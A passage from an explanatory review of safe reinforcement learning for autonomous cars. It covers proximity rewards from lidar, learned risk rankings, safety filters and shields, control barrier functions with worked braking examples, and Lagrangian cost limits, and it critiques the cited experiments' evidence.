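r = 8 − 60 × [smallest reading < 1.1] − 2^(7 − m).

The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The number m is the average of the shortest readings, which make up a fixed fraction of the list. Averaging makes the reward less sensitive to a single noisy reading.

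The researchers trained a shared starting policy in AirSim, a driving simulator, and multiplied the toy cars' readings by 6.67 to match its scale, so the threshold of 1.1 corresponds to 16.5 centimetres on the real track. The reward is 8 − 1 = 7 when m is 7, zero when m is 4 (60 centimetres on the track), and −24 when m is 2. When m is just above 1.1, the last term is about 60, as large as the collision penalty. The reward therefore strongly favours turning away well before the software declares a collision.

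Each car then continued to learn on an indoor track. A server averaged the networks of all the agents every two minutes, and each car replaced its network with the latest average every three minutes. This is federated learning, in which participants share what they have learned but not their raw data. In one version, a simulated car in AirSim also took part. Liang and colleagues then tested the cars on a harder track for 50 laps each. Cars that had learned separately had 73 collisions in total, those that had shared their networks had 53, and those that had also shared with the simulator had 41.

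All three versions used the same reward, so the fall from 73 to 41 is evidence that sharing helps, but it doesn't show whether the lidar reward works better than a penalty for contact. The counts may also include near misses, because a short reading registered as a collision in training.

The threshold also did not guarantee that the cars stopped short of the walls. The agent acted every 0.25 seconds, and a car travelling faster than 0.66 m/s covers more than 16.5 centimetres in that time. Such a car could be outside the threshold at one decision and touching the wall by the next.

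### How much detail the agent needs

More distance readings do not necessarily make learning easier. In *Move, Don't Think*, Kohlbrenner, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoid robots to dodge balls thrown at 4 to 6 m/s. Each robot had 64 proximity sensors spread over its body. With one sensor type, each sensor measured distances in an 8 by 8 grid of directions, so the policy received 4,096 numbers at each step. They compared these raw readings with several reduced versions, using the same small network and at most 3,000 rounds of training.

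With the raw readings, the typical robot needed 2,970 rounds to succeed in 10% of its attempts. When a neural network compressed the readings to 512 numbers, the robot needed 1,613. With only the smallest reading from each sensor, 64 numbers in all, it needed 770, and it reached 25% after 1,026. The robots with raw readings never reached 25%. Sensors that covered a wide area and returned a single distance did better still, though Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute part of this to the wider coverage.

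Some robots also had a world model, a learned model that predicted future sensor readings and whether the ball would hit. This slowed learning: robots that received the predictions as well as the smallest readings needed 1,738 rounds to reach 10%, compared with 770 without the predictions. Prediction errors cannot fully explain the delay, because true information about the future also slowed learning. Robots that received only the ball's true current position needed 338 rounds, while those that also received its true position at impact needed 625.

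These findings concern what the agent observes. It still learned from impacts, since the reward had no proximity term, balls hit the robots throughout training, and each hit ended the episode. The network was also deliberately small, and a larger one might make better use of the extra numbers. A car could similarly keep only the smallest lidar reading in each of a dozen sectors, but it may need more detail than a robot dodging one ball, for example to judge whether it fits between two parked vans.

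### Learning the order of risks

Every formula so far contains numbers that a person chose, such as a threshold or a weight. In *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that driving risk has no objectively correct value for a network to learn from, but that it is often clear which of two places is more dangerous. Their system, DRiF, learns from recorded expert driving in CARLA rather than by reinforcement learning. It plans a path and predicts a risk value for each point on an overhead map.

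To make the training labels, software selects 300 points in each frame and compares pairs of them. The most dangerous class consists of points that the car and another road user would occupy at the same time. Next come points where their paths cross at different times, and then points that another road user will occupy without such a conflict. If two points fall in the same class, the software compares their detailed scores and ignores small differences. The network then learns by reducing

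loss = max(0, g − y(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the predicted risks of the two points, y is +1 if point i is riskier and −1 if it is safer, and g is the minimum gap the designer wants between the two predictions. Suppose g = 1 and the network gives the riskier point 2.4 and the safer one 2.1. The loss is 0.7, and it reaches zero once the riskier point scores at least 1 more than the other. Adding 100 to both predictions would not change the loss, so the loss constrains only the difference between them, not their absolute values.

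Tian and colleagues tested DRiF on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes, against TF++, the strongest of the existing systems in their comparison.

| System and input | Successful routes | Routes with a collision | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRiF, four frames | 75.91% | 15.91% | 1.955 |
| TF++, four frames | 69.09% | 22.73% | 2.757 |
| DRiF, one frame | 67.27% | 25.45% | 2.861 |
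| TF++, one frame | 69.09% | 20.45% | 2.714 |

With four frames, DRiF had collisions on 35 routes and TF++ on 50. With a single frame, DRiF did worse than TF++ on all three measures. This may be because the risk labels depend on where other road users are heading, which is hard to tell from one frame. The published results don't include the spread between training runs, so it is unclear how much of either difference is due to chance.

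The best evidence for learning an order comes from a version of DRiF that learned the hand-made scores directly instead. It succeeded on 70.45% of routes, only slightly better than TF++ and about five percentage points below the version that learned from comparisons. DRiF still relies on hand-made rules to determine the classes and their order. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that three sources of risk are too few for real roads.

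### When near is not dangerous

A pedestrian standing on the pavement and one stepping off it can be the same distance from a car, but the car needs to brake only for the second. Huang and colleagues use this case to argue that a reward needs to reflect meaning as well as geometry. They use the vision-language score described earlier, which can account for the pedestrian's movement. Vision-language models take 0.5 to 2 seconds to respond, but a car has to update its controls every 0.02 to 0.1 seconds, so the finished policy runs without them.

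This method has not yet proved reliable in unfamiliar places. In four simulated towns not used in training, the agent succeeded on an average of 5.8% of routes, compared with 14.3% for ChatScene-PPO. The agent's collisions were slower, averaging 4.93 km/h against 10.84 km/h for ChatScene-PPO.

Rewarding distance can also encourage bad driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications and found that at least 13 used reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for behaviour that the designer expects to help. One publication rewarded greater distance from other vehicles. Knox and colleagues warn that it is often easy to find situations where such a reward discourages good driving. For example, a car that earns more for staying away from a lorry might move closer to a cyclist.

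They recommend that designers define the true reward separately and use a form of shaping that provably leaves the best policies unchanged. The standard form adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s and s′ are the situations before and after the action, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is any score for a situation, such as minus the inverse distance. The agent loses reward as it approaches an obstacle and regains it as it moves away. Over an episode, the discounted total of these additions depends only on where the episode starts and ends.

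If the true reward gives an agent no reason to avoid collisions, shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged cannot supply one. It can only help the agent learn sooner what the true reward already favours. To replace the crash penalty, the designer has to put proximity into the objective itself, through a reward term, a cost function or a virtual collision. A poor choice of signal will then change which policy is best.

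### Glass and hidden vehicles

A proximity signal is only as accurate as the distance reading it uses. When a lidar pulse passes through a glass door, the sensor may return the distance to the wall behind. If the policy and the reward both use that reading, the agent earns full reward for driving at the glass, and training doesn't correct the error until the agent hits it. Adding a sensor that works differently can help, such as the ultrasound on the *SAFER* robot. A simulator can also compute the reward from the true position of the glass, though the policy still has to recognise glass from real sensor readings later.

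Other vehicles can also block the sensor's view. Cai and colleagues describe a car turning left at a junction while an oncoming lorry hides a small car from its lidar. They give their policy three frames covering one second, so the network can use what was visible a moment earlier. The earlier frames cannot help if the small car was hidden for the whole second. The other learned policies in their comparison also received three frames, so the results do not show how much the extra frames contributed.

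### Cars that stand still

A large proximity penalty, like a large crash penalty, can make standing still the best policy. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) warns that if the weight on the desired speed is too small compared with the other penalties, the car may stay still.

Suppose a car moves one metre per step and earns +1 for each metre. For the next 20 metres it drives between parked vehicles, where a proximity penalty of 3 makes the net reward −2 per step. The road beyond is clear and endless. With a discount factor of 0.99, the narrow stretch is worth about −36 and the road beyond about +82, so driving on is better than stopping. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two parts are worth about −18 and +1, so the car should stop before the first parked vehicle and stay there. Raising the penalty to 6 makes stopping better even at 0.99.

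A signal that only describes danger can also leave a car barely moving. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained with *LORD*, a method that penalises the agent when a scene resembles a description of danger, travelled an average of 4 metres per test episode and completed no routes. A small bonus for every step without a collision, another design listed in the 2025 review, doesn't solve the problem, because a parked car receives it too.

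The usual remedy for a car that stands still is to reward progress and adjust the reward weights until it moves. The designers of the roadside-unit system chose their weights this way over repeated training runs. Knox and colleagues caution that tuning a reward until the agent performs well can have unexamined consequences. The DeepRacer study kept its toy car moving by offering it only two speeds, 0.5 and 1 m/s, but a car on a road has to be able to stop.

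A better signal can reduce the conflict. If the car is penalized only when its stopping distance exceeds the distance to something in its path, it can pass between parked vehicles at 2 m/s without losing any reward. The designer still has to reward progress, because otherwise the car gains nothing by moving.

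## How does a safety filter keep an exploring agent from crashing?

A reward or penalty can discourage a dangerous action only after the agent has tried it. A safety filter, or shield, checks each action before the car carries it out. If the filter's predictions are correct, the agent can explore without any collisions, even simulated ones, so its training meets the strict definition of learning without collision experience.

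### From proposal to action

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 30 metres from a parked van, and the agent proposes to accelerate because it is still exploring. Without a filter, the car accelerates and the agent learns from whatever happens next. A safety filter first predicts where the action would lead. If the car could still avoid a collision afterwards, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe one, such as braking. The car carries out the chosen action, and the learning algorithm records the new observation and the reward.

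*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places for the filter. It can remove unsafe actions from the agent's list before the agent chooses, or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Replacement also works with a finished policy that wasn't designed for a filter. In one version, the agent ranks several actions and the filter takes the highest-ranked safe one.

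A safety filter has to look more than one step ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The filter therefore has to keep the car out of every state from which it can no longer avoid the fall. The remaining states make up the safe set, and filters differ mainly in how they calculate it.

### A shield computed from a rule

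Alshiekh and colleagues start with a rule written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "the car never touches a wall". They also need an abstraction, a coarse model of how the surroundings might respond to each action. An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings always respond in the worst way the abstraction allows. It finds every situation from which the car can obey the rule indefinitely, and the shield permits only actions that lead to those situations.

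One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Once its valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds and can let in 2 litres per second. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 more could flow in. The algorithm that computes the shield derived this limit from the rule and the abstraction, rather than taking it from the designers.

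In the driving test, a simulated car learned to circle a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. At each step, it moved 3 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5°. The shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. This was enough because the car's tightest turn had a radius of about 23 pixels, so it could turn away from a wall well within 60 pixels. Computing the shield took two seconds.

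The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded agent, which was still crashing at the end of the experiment. This clearly demonstrates the principle, but it is limited evidence about driving because the walls did not move and the published results are reward curves rather than crash counts.

The shield's guarantee holds only while the surroundings behave as the abstraction allows. If they do anything else, the algorithm counts the game as won by the car, so safety is not guaranteed from then on. Pedestrians are harder to describe in an abstraction than walls because they may do almost anything.

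### Accepting a small risk

If an abstraction allows for everything a pedestrian might do, the car may have no permitted action left. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, avoid this by accepting a small risk. Their filter permits action a in situation s only if

P(s, a) > λ,

where P(s, a) is the highest achievable probability of completing the manoeuvre without a collision after taking that action. They set λ to 0.9999.

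To calculate P, software assigns 1 to situations in which the car has reached its goal and 0 to collisions. It then works backwards through all other situations:

P(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) × max P(s′, a′).

Here Pr(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, the sum runs over all possible next situations, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The software repeats the calculation until the values converge.

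Bouton and colleagues tested the method on a simulated left turn at a junction without traffic lights. The agent chose between hard braking, moderate braking, constant speed and acceleration. The researchers divided positions into steps of 2 metres and car speeds into steps of 2 m/s. This gave 204 states for the agent's car, 793 for another car and 145 for a pedestrian, or about 23 million combinations. To avoid calculating P for every combination, they solved the problem separately for the other car and for the pedestrian, and permitted only actions that were acceptable in both. If no action was acceptable in both, the car braked hard.

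The table compares agents trained with and without the restriction across 10,000 test runs per scenario. A collision rate of 0.96% means 96 crashes in 10,000 runs.

| Scenario | Collisions, unrestricted | Collisions, restricted | Average steps, unrestricted | Average steps, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.63% | 0.00% | 22.71 | 17.24 |
| Car | 0.20% | 0.00% | 14.80 | 22.44 |
| Car and pedestrian | 0.96% | 0.00% | 22.16 | 28.47 |

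The restricted agent also had no collisions during its million steps of training with the car and the pedestrian. Because it never received the collision penalty, it only had to learn to complete the turn quickly from the rest of the reward. A policy that chose at random among the permitted actions had no collisions either, so the filter was enough to prevent them. That policy took about 87 steps to complete the turn, and learning shortened this.

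The restricted agent took longer than the unrestricted one in the two scenarios with another car. In the hardest scenario, it took 28% more steps. But raising the unrestricted agent's collision penalty did not make it equally safe. At a penalty of 5, the unrestricted agent stayed at its starting position.

A policy that crashed once in 10,000 runs on average would still have about a 37% chance of completing the 10,000-run test without a collision, so this result does not confirm a success probability of 0.9999. The calculation of P also assumes that the car takes the safest available action from the next step onwards, which an exploring agent does not do. If each of 28 steps carried the full risk that the filter tolerates, the risk for the whole turn could approach 0.28%. A risk that high would have produced about 28 crashes in the test, so the actual risk was probably much lower.

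These results also depend on the traffic model. Bouton and colleagues describe only one model of how other road users behave, so they probably tested the filter on the same kind of traffic they had computed it for. They also assumed that the other car's intended turning direction is always available to the filter.

### Predicting the next few seconds

Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, use a filter that predicts traffic only until the car has completed its turn, rather than calculating a probability for every situation. The filter assumes that other vehicles keep their present speed and surrounds each one with a region of uncertainty. This region starts with a 2-metre allowance for detection errors and grows over time to cover some braking and acceleration.

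The software then simulates the turn with each of three accelerations. If the region around the agent's car would overlap the region around another vehicle, the filter removes that acceleration. The agent chooses from those that remain, or it waits.

Isele and colleagues trained each network on 20,000 simulated turns and recorded no collisions, with a closest approach of 4 metres. Neither of their two rewards penalised crashes. One gave the agent 1 point for completing the turn and deducted 0.1 for every step on which another vehicle was braking. The other increased with the smallest distance to another vehicle and penalised the agent for running out of time.

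The agent rewarded for distance learned to aim for the middle of a gap in traffic and often waited a little longer when traffic was light. The other agent learned to aim for the front of the gap, so the vehicle behind it had less need to brake. A proximity reward can therefore influence how a car drives even when a filter already prevents crashes.

The guarantee behind this filter is weak. Isele and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average. They bound the chance that a vehicle leaves a margin of k standard deviations in the dangerous direction at 1 / (2k²), which is valid if errors in both directions are equally likely. For a margin of six standard deviations, the limit is about 1.4% per vehicle, far above what they observed in the simulator. The guarantee also requires that other drivers behave according to a known distribution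 and do not try to cause a crash.

### A barrier function for the parked van

A control barrier function describes the safe set with a formula instead of a table. Its value, h, is at least zero in the safe set, and the filter limits how fast h may fall. For a car approaching a parked van, a designer could use

h = d − v² / (2a) − m,

where d is the gap to the van, v is the car's speed, a is its maximum braking deceleration, and m is the gap that should remain when the car has stopped. This is the stopping margin for a parked van, with a standstill gap in place of the reaction distance.

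Suppose d = 30 m, v = 15 m/s, a = 6 m/s² and m = 2 m. The car needs 18.75 m to brake to a stop, so h = 30 − 18.75 − 2 = 9.25 m.

The designer requires h to fall no faster than h per second:

dh/dt ≥ −h.

At the moment, h may fall by at most 9.25 metres per second. When h is 1 metre, it may fall by at most 1 metre per second. If h always falls at the maximum permitted rate, it follows the curve 9.25 × e⁻ᵗ, where t is time in seconds. This curve approaches zero but never reaches it, so the car stays in the safe set.

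The filter has to turn this requirement into a limit on acceleration, u. The gap shrinks at speed v, and the speed changes at rate u, so

dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u.

Putting this into the requirement and rearranging gives

u ≤ a(h/v − 1).

In the example, the limit is 6 × (9.25/15 − 1) = −2.3 m/s². The agent's action is to accelerate at 2 m/s², so the filter overrides it and brakes at 2.3 m/s². If the agent's action had been to brake at 3 m/s², the filter would not have changed it. A tenth of a second later, h is about 8.3 metres and the limit is −2.6 m/s², so the filter brakes a little harder. At h = 0, the limit is −6 m/s², the hardest the car can brake.

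A filter that intervened only at the last moment would have let the car accelerate at first, since it could still have stopped in time. About half a second later, it would have had to apply full braking. The barrier function intervenes earlier and brakes more gently.

The designer can adjust this by allowing h to fall at up to κh per second, which makes the acceleration limit a(κh/v − 1). In the example, the car would already have to brake at about 4.2 m/s² with κ = 0.5, while with κ = 2 it could still accelerate at 1.4 m/s².

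The derivation assumes that the filter adjusts the acceleration continuously, but a real controller holds each action for a short time. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second. The margin m can absorb part of the resulting error. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) instead estimates the change in h over a whole time step and includes a term for the error in this estimate.

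### What if the model is wrong?

A safety filter can cause a collision if it is set for harder braking than the car can achieve. On a wet road, the car in the example might be able to brake at only 4 m/s². It would then need about 28.1 metres to stop, so full braking at 30 metres would stop it just short of the van. A filter still set for 6 m/s² would start by braking at only 2.3 m/s². If the agent kept commanding acceleration, the filter would reach full braking about 0.8 seconds later, and the car would hit the van at about 1.4 m/s.

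When the vehicle ahead is moving, the filter's limit on the agent's acceleration also depends on what the designer assumes it will do. If that vehicle can brake as hard as the agent's car, the designer can add its braking distance to h, as in the stopping margin. Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s with a gap of 10 metres, so h = 8 metres. If the designer assumes that the car ahead may brake fully at any moment, the agent's acceleration can be at most −2.8 m/s², so its car must brake. If the designer assumes that the car ahead will keep its speed, the limit is +3.2 m/s², so the agent's car may accelerate.

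*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions for Ramp Merging* (Udatha, Lyu and Dolan, 2022) treats errors in the predicted motion as random, with a known average and spread, and requires the barrier condition to hold with a chosen probability. To achieve this, the condition includes an allowance for error that grows with the spread and the required probability. For normally distributed errors, a probability of 99% needs an allowance of 2.33 standard deviations. The learning algorithm includes this condition as a constraint, so there is no separate filter.

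In Udatha and colleagues' CARLA simulation, the car had to keep 8 metres from a vehicle on the main road. As the car neared this distance, the policy braked fully, and when the gap grew again it moved towards full throttle. The published plots show the car keeping its distance, but they do not give a collision rate over many merges. Udatha and colleagues warn that a car that follows a safety rule strictly may brake in a way the driver behind does not expect.

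Sometimes no action satisfies all the constraints. When this happens, Isele and colleagues' car waits at the junction, while Bouton and colleagues' car brakes hard. Waiting before a junction is usually safe, but braking hard on a motorway may not be.

### Using lidar distances in a barrier

The car's software can calculate d, the distance to the parked van, from a lidar scan. A ray at an angle θ that returns a distance r has hit a point r cos θ ahead of the sensor and r sin θ to the side. The software ignores points outside the strip of road that the car is about to cover, takes the smallest forward distance among the rest, and subtracts the distance from the sensor to the front bumper. It doesn't need to identify the object as a van.

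A safety filter works less well for moving obstacles, because ordinary distance readings do not include speed. The software can estimate speed by comparing two scans, but small errors in distance become large errors in speed. If each reading can be off by 3 centimetres and the scans are a tenth of a second apart, the calculated closing speed can be off by 0.6 m/s. The software may also mistakenly compare points on two different objects.

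A more basic problem is that the barrier condition limits how fast h may fall but cannot prevent a sudden drop. If a pedestrian steps out from behind the van 12 metres ahead of the car, h falls at once to 12 − 18.75 − 2 = −8.75 metres. The formula then requires braking at 9.5 m/s², which the car cannot achieve. The filter therefore has to slow the car before it passes places where someone may be hidden.

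Many experiments avoid these problems by giving the filter exact information. For example, Xu and Alrifaee's simulated vehicles receive one another's states by radio. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) note that most safe reinforcement learning methods with barrier functions use a model of the system, and that many assume the barrier is already known. Their method learns both, using a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe.

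### Highway traffic with and without forced lane changes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter in busier traffic. The agent could accelerate, hold its speed, slow down or change lanes. The filter checked the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind, both in the car's own lane and in the next one. The gap ahead counted as safe if the car could avoid a collision even when the leading vehicle braked as hard as possible.

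A table then converted these checks into permitted actions. If only the gap ahead was too short, the car could slow down or change lane. If the next lane was also blocked, it could only slow down. If the gaps ahead and behind were both too short and the next lane was blocked, it had to hold its speed. This last rule can still lead to a crash, since a car that holds its speed will hit a vehicle ahead that keeps braking.

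Yan and colleagues trained the agent in six CARLA scenes. In three of them, vehicles in the next lane sometimes forced their way in front of the agent's car. The table gives the share of episodes without a collision. The simpler filter, from earlier work, tries the agent's actions in order of estimated value and takes the first safe one.

| Scene | Training, no filter | Training, simpler filter | Training, new method | Tests, new method |
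|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Merging | 0.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Exiting | 0.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 0.0% | 75.5% | 100.0% | 92.9% |
| Merging, forced lane changes | 4.7% | 36.4% | 100.0% | 95.4% |
| Exiting, forced lane changes | 0.0% | 19.9% | 100.0% | 92.7% |

The new method's perfect training record is the strongest result here for learning without collisions in traffic. The simpler filter did almost as well in ordinary traffic but much worse with forced lane changes, partly because of how it represented the road. When the researchers added their own rules for assigning vehicles to lanes, which count a vehicle close to the line as being in both lanes, the simpler filter's training rates with forced lane changes rose to 98.9%, 93.8% and 83.4%.

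The finished policy still crashed in tests, in about 5% to 7% of episodes with forced lane changes and in 13.4% of episodes in a separate test on a three-lane road. A vehicle that forces its way in can leave a gap that is already too short, as the pedestrian behind the van did. This may explain the crashes in the tests, but it makes it harder to explain why there were none in training.

The training figures are also doubtful. Yan and colleagues define the measure as the share of training episodes without a collision, but later call it the number of training collisions. The values fit the first description better. But by that definition, the agent without a filter had a collision in every training episode in the ordinary merging scene, while its finished policy avoided collisions in 97.3% of tests. Random exploration could explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

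The experiment was also easier than motorway driving because the agent's car could not exceed 10 m/s (36 km/h) and the simulator gave the filter the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles. The filter has not yet been tested with noisy lidar readings at motorway speeds.

### Does the agent come to depend on the filter?

An agent can come to depend on its filter, like the car on the closed lot, which may never have learned to slow down because its braking system always stopped it in time. The agent receives the same reward whether it chooses to brake or the filter brakes for it, so it can't learn from its data that braking is better than accelerating.

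Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's value estimates are inaccurate in dangerous situations, because it avoids those situations during training. They keep the filter running after training, and the car takes the safest known action when no action meets the limit. Their zero collision rates are for the policy and filter together, so they do not show how the policy would drive alone.

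One remedy is to penalise the agent whenever the filter overrides it. If each override deducts 1 point, an agent that selects acceleration on 20 dangerous steps loses 20 points. An agent that selects enough braking on those steps produces the same motion but loses nothing. The penalty therefore makes braking the better choice without a crash.

Alshiekh and colleagues compared training with and without such a penalty for a robot moving on a grid. On a 15 by 9 grid with a moving opponent, the only agent to find the best route trained without the penalty and ranked three actions for the filter to choose from. The agents with the penalty settled on worse routes. On a smaller grid, however, an agent with the penalty and three ranked actions reached the highest reward. So the penalty can make learning harder, but it does not always do so.

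The penalty could make the agent too cautious. Isele and colleagues point out that their filter removes some safe actions because it has to allow for uncertainty. A penalised agent would learn to avoid those actions too, and could keep avoiding them after the designer improved the filter.

Alshiekh and colleagues state that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the filter has to stay on whether or not the agent was penalised. A designer who wants to remove it needs a separate guarantee for the policy alone, like the one from Wagener and colleagues, or at least tests with the filter switched off.

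### Barrier values as a reward

Xu and Alrifaee use the barrier condition as a reward instead of a filter. They make this choice because a filter can need too much computation when many vehicles interact. For each action, software calculates how far the action meets or breaks the condition. In the parked-van example, this value is

ψ = dh/dt + h.

Braking at 2.3 m/s² gives ψ = 0, which just meets the condition that ψ be at least zero. Braking at 1 m/s² gives −3.25, and accelerating at 2 m/s² gives −10.75, so both violate it. An action that meets the condition gets no penalty. Otherwise, the penalty grows in proportion to the violation, up to a maximum of 1. If the designer has the penalty reach its maximum at a violation of 10, the three actions get penalties of 0, 0.325 and 1.

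In the same situation, time to collision is 2 seconds whichever pedal the agent presses. The barrier value is more informative because it distinguishes a good action from a bad one before the distance changes. A penalty for being overridden also depends on the proposed action, but the barrier value reflects how large a correction the action needs as well.

Xu and Alrifaee tested this reward on simulated model-scale vehicles, which drove through a four-way junction at up to 1 m/s. They compared it with a penalty based on distance and one based on time to collision. All three rewards also included a term for progress. They trained policies with a range of settings for each reward. In each one-minute test, the vehicles earned 1 point for every successful exit and lost 1 for every collision, with a small deduction for rough driving.

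| Safety part of the reward | Average score over all settings | Best score | Filter activation, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier value | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The last column shows how strongly a filter would have needed to correct each policy. The researchers ran a filter in the background and calculated its corrections without applying them. A designer could use the same test to measure how much any policy depends on its filter.

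The average scores strongly favour the barrier reward, but they depend on which settings the researchers chose to test. The barrier reward had one safety setting to tune, while each of the others had two. With the best settings, its advantage over the time-to-collision reward was much smaller, at 8.5 to 7.7. This suggests that the barrier reward's main benefit is that it is easier to tune. The scores also combine exits and collisions, so they do not show how many crashes each policy had.

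The training reward contained no collision penalty, but vehicles still collided, and the simulator then moved them to a new starting position. The experiment is therefore another case of learning with collision experience but no collision penalty. A designer could use a filter to prevent crashes and the barrier reward to teach the agent to need fewer corrections, but Xu and Alrifaee did not test this combination.

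## How can a safety limit be learned from data?

A safety filter needs a model of how hard the car brakes and what other road users may do. Without an exact model, an agent can estimate from its own driving which situations and actions break a stated limit. It then has to collect data before it knows which ones do, and most methods of this kind let it break the limit while it learns.

### A price on violations

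Most of these methods start from a constrained decision problem, also called a constrained Markov decision process. On every step, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward. The cost is zero or more and measures how badly the step broke the limit. In the standard form, which *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) still uses for driving, the task is to find the policy π that

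maximises R(π) while C(π) ≤ d.

R(π) is the expected discounted sum of the rewards, C(π) is the same sum for the costs, and the designer chooses the limit d.

The Lagrangian method combines the two sums into one score,

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where λ, the multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. The agent changes its policy to raise the score. After each round of driving, the algorithm changes the price:

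new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where η sets the size of the change. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose the cost is 1 for every step on which a car is less than 2 metres from an obstacle, the limit is 5 such steps per episode, and η is 0.01. For simplicity, suppose also that there is no discounting and that the agent chooses between three styles of driving. The fast style earns a reward of 100 at a cost of 40, the medium style 90 at a cost of 20, and the careful style 80 at a cost of 4.

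| Round | Price λ | Style with the best score | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 40 |
| 2 | 0.35 | Fast | 40 |
| 3 | 0.70 | Careful | 4 |
| 4 | 0.69 | Careful | 4 |
| 11 | 0.62 | Medium | 20 |
| 12 | 0.77 | Careful | 4 |

In the first two rounds, the agent breaks the 2-metre rule eight times as often as the limit allows, because the penalty rises only after the agent has broken the rule too often. A starting penalty of 0.70 would avoid those rounds here, but only because the example assumes the agent already knows how often each style breaks the rule. A real agent has to estimate those rates from violations.

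The violations also come back. While the agent drives carefully, the penalty weight falls by 0.01 per round, until the medium style becomes worthwhile again in round 11. From then on, every sixteenth round is a medium one, and the average cost is (15 × 4 + 20) / 16 = 5, exactly the limit the designer set for the average.

### What an average conceals

A limit on average cost can allow a crash and rule out a careful pass. Suppose the car in the example drives straight at a parked van at 10 metres per second. At ten steps per second, it spends two steps within 2 metres of the van before the collision ends the episode, so the total cost is 2, which is within the limit of 5. If the car instead creeps past the van at 2 metres per second with a metre to spare, it spends at least 25 steps alongside a 5-metre van, so the total cost is at least 25, which exceeds the limit.

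A better cost, such as one that heavily penalizes contact, would fix this example, but the limit would still apply to the average cost. If a collision costs 10 and the limit is 0.1, the agent can crash once in a hundred episodes and stay within the limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that any limit above zero permits some violations and makes the designer pick an arbitrary level of acceptable risk. Because costs are never negative, a limit of zero in theory rules out all violations.

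Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave several standard constrained methods a limit of zero, and all of them kept breaking it even after their policies had settled. The researchers attribute this to the agents learning about danger only from costs they have already incurred. As an agent improves and violations become rare, it receives almost no cost signal and forgets what to avoid. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the same reason why constrained methods fail to reach zero violations.

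### A lidar test of the Lagrangian method

Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Safety Constraints in Autonomous Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the Lagrangian method on a simulated car with lidar, which had to reach a goal among stationary rectangular obstacles. They compared PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used learning algorithm, with Lagrangian PPO, which adds a cost and a price. The cost on each step was

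c = the car's speed if an obstacle is within 0.5 metres, and 0 otherwise.

A car moving at 1 metre per second, 40 centimetres from an obstacle, therefore incurs a cost even though it hasn't touched anything. The table shows how the trained policies performed on held-out test tasks.

| Result | PPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 96.25% | 94.5% |
| Collided | 3.75% | 3.5% |
| Neither | 0% | 2.0% |
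| Average closest approach on successful runs | 0.61 m | 0.67 m |

The difference in collisions is tiny. If the test had 400 tasks, which would fit the percentages, PPO crashed 15 times and Lagrangian PPO 14. The extra 6 centimetres of clearance is more in line with what the cost is designed to encourage. In some tasks, the Lagrangian agent neither finished nor crashed but stopped abruptly in front of an obstacle, which Angulo and colleagues count as safe.

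During training, PPO improved sooner than the constrained agent but broke the limit more. The paper's abstract describes this difference as fewer collisions for the constrained agent, but its account of training describes violations of the limit, most of which may have been near approaches rather than collisions. Both agents still hit obstacles after training, so both almost certainly collided during it.

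Angulo and colleagues chose this cost so that the car could pass close to obstacles at a tolerable speed. However, slowing down hardly reduces the total cost over an episode. At ten steps per second, a car that drives 3 metres beside a wall at 1 metre per second incurs a cost of 1 on each of 30 steps. At 2 metres per second, it incurs a cost of 2 on each of 15 steps, for the same total of 30. Apart from the effect of discounting, the total depends on how far the car drives near obstacles, not on its speed. If the cost grew with the square of the speed, the faster car's total would be twice as large as the slower car's.

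### Limiting the worst moment

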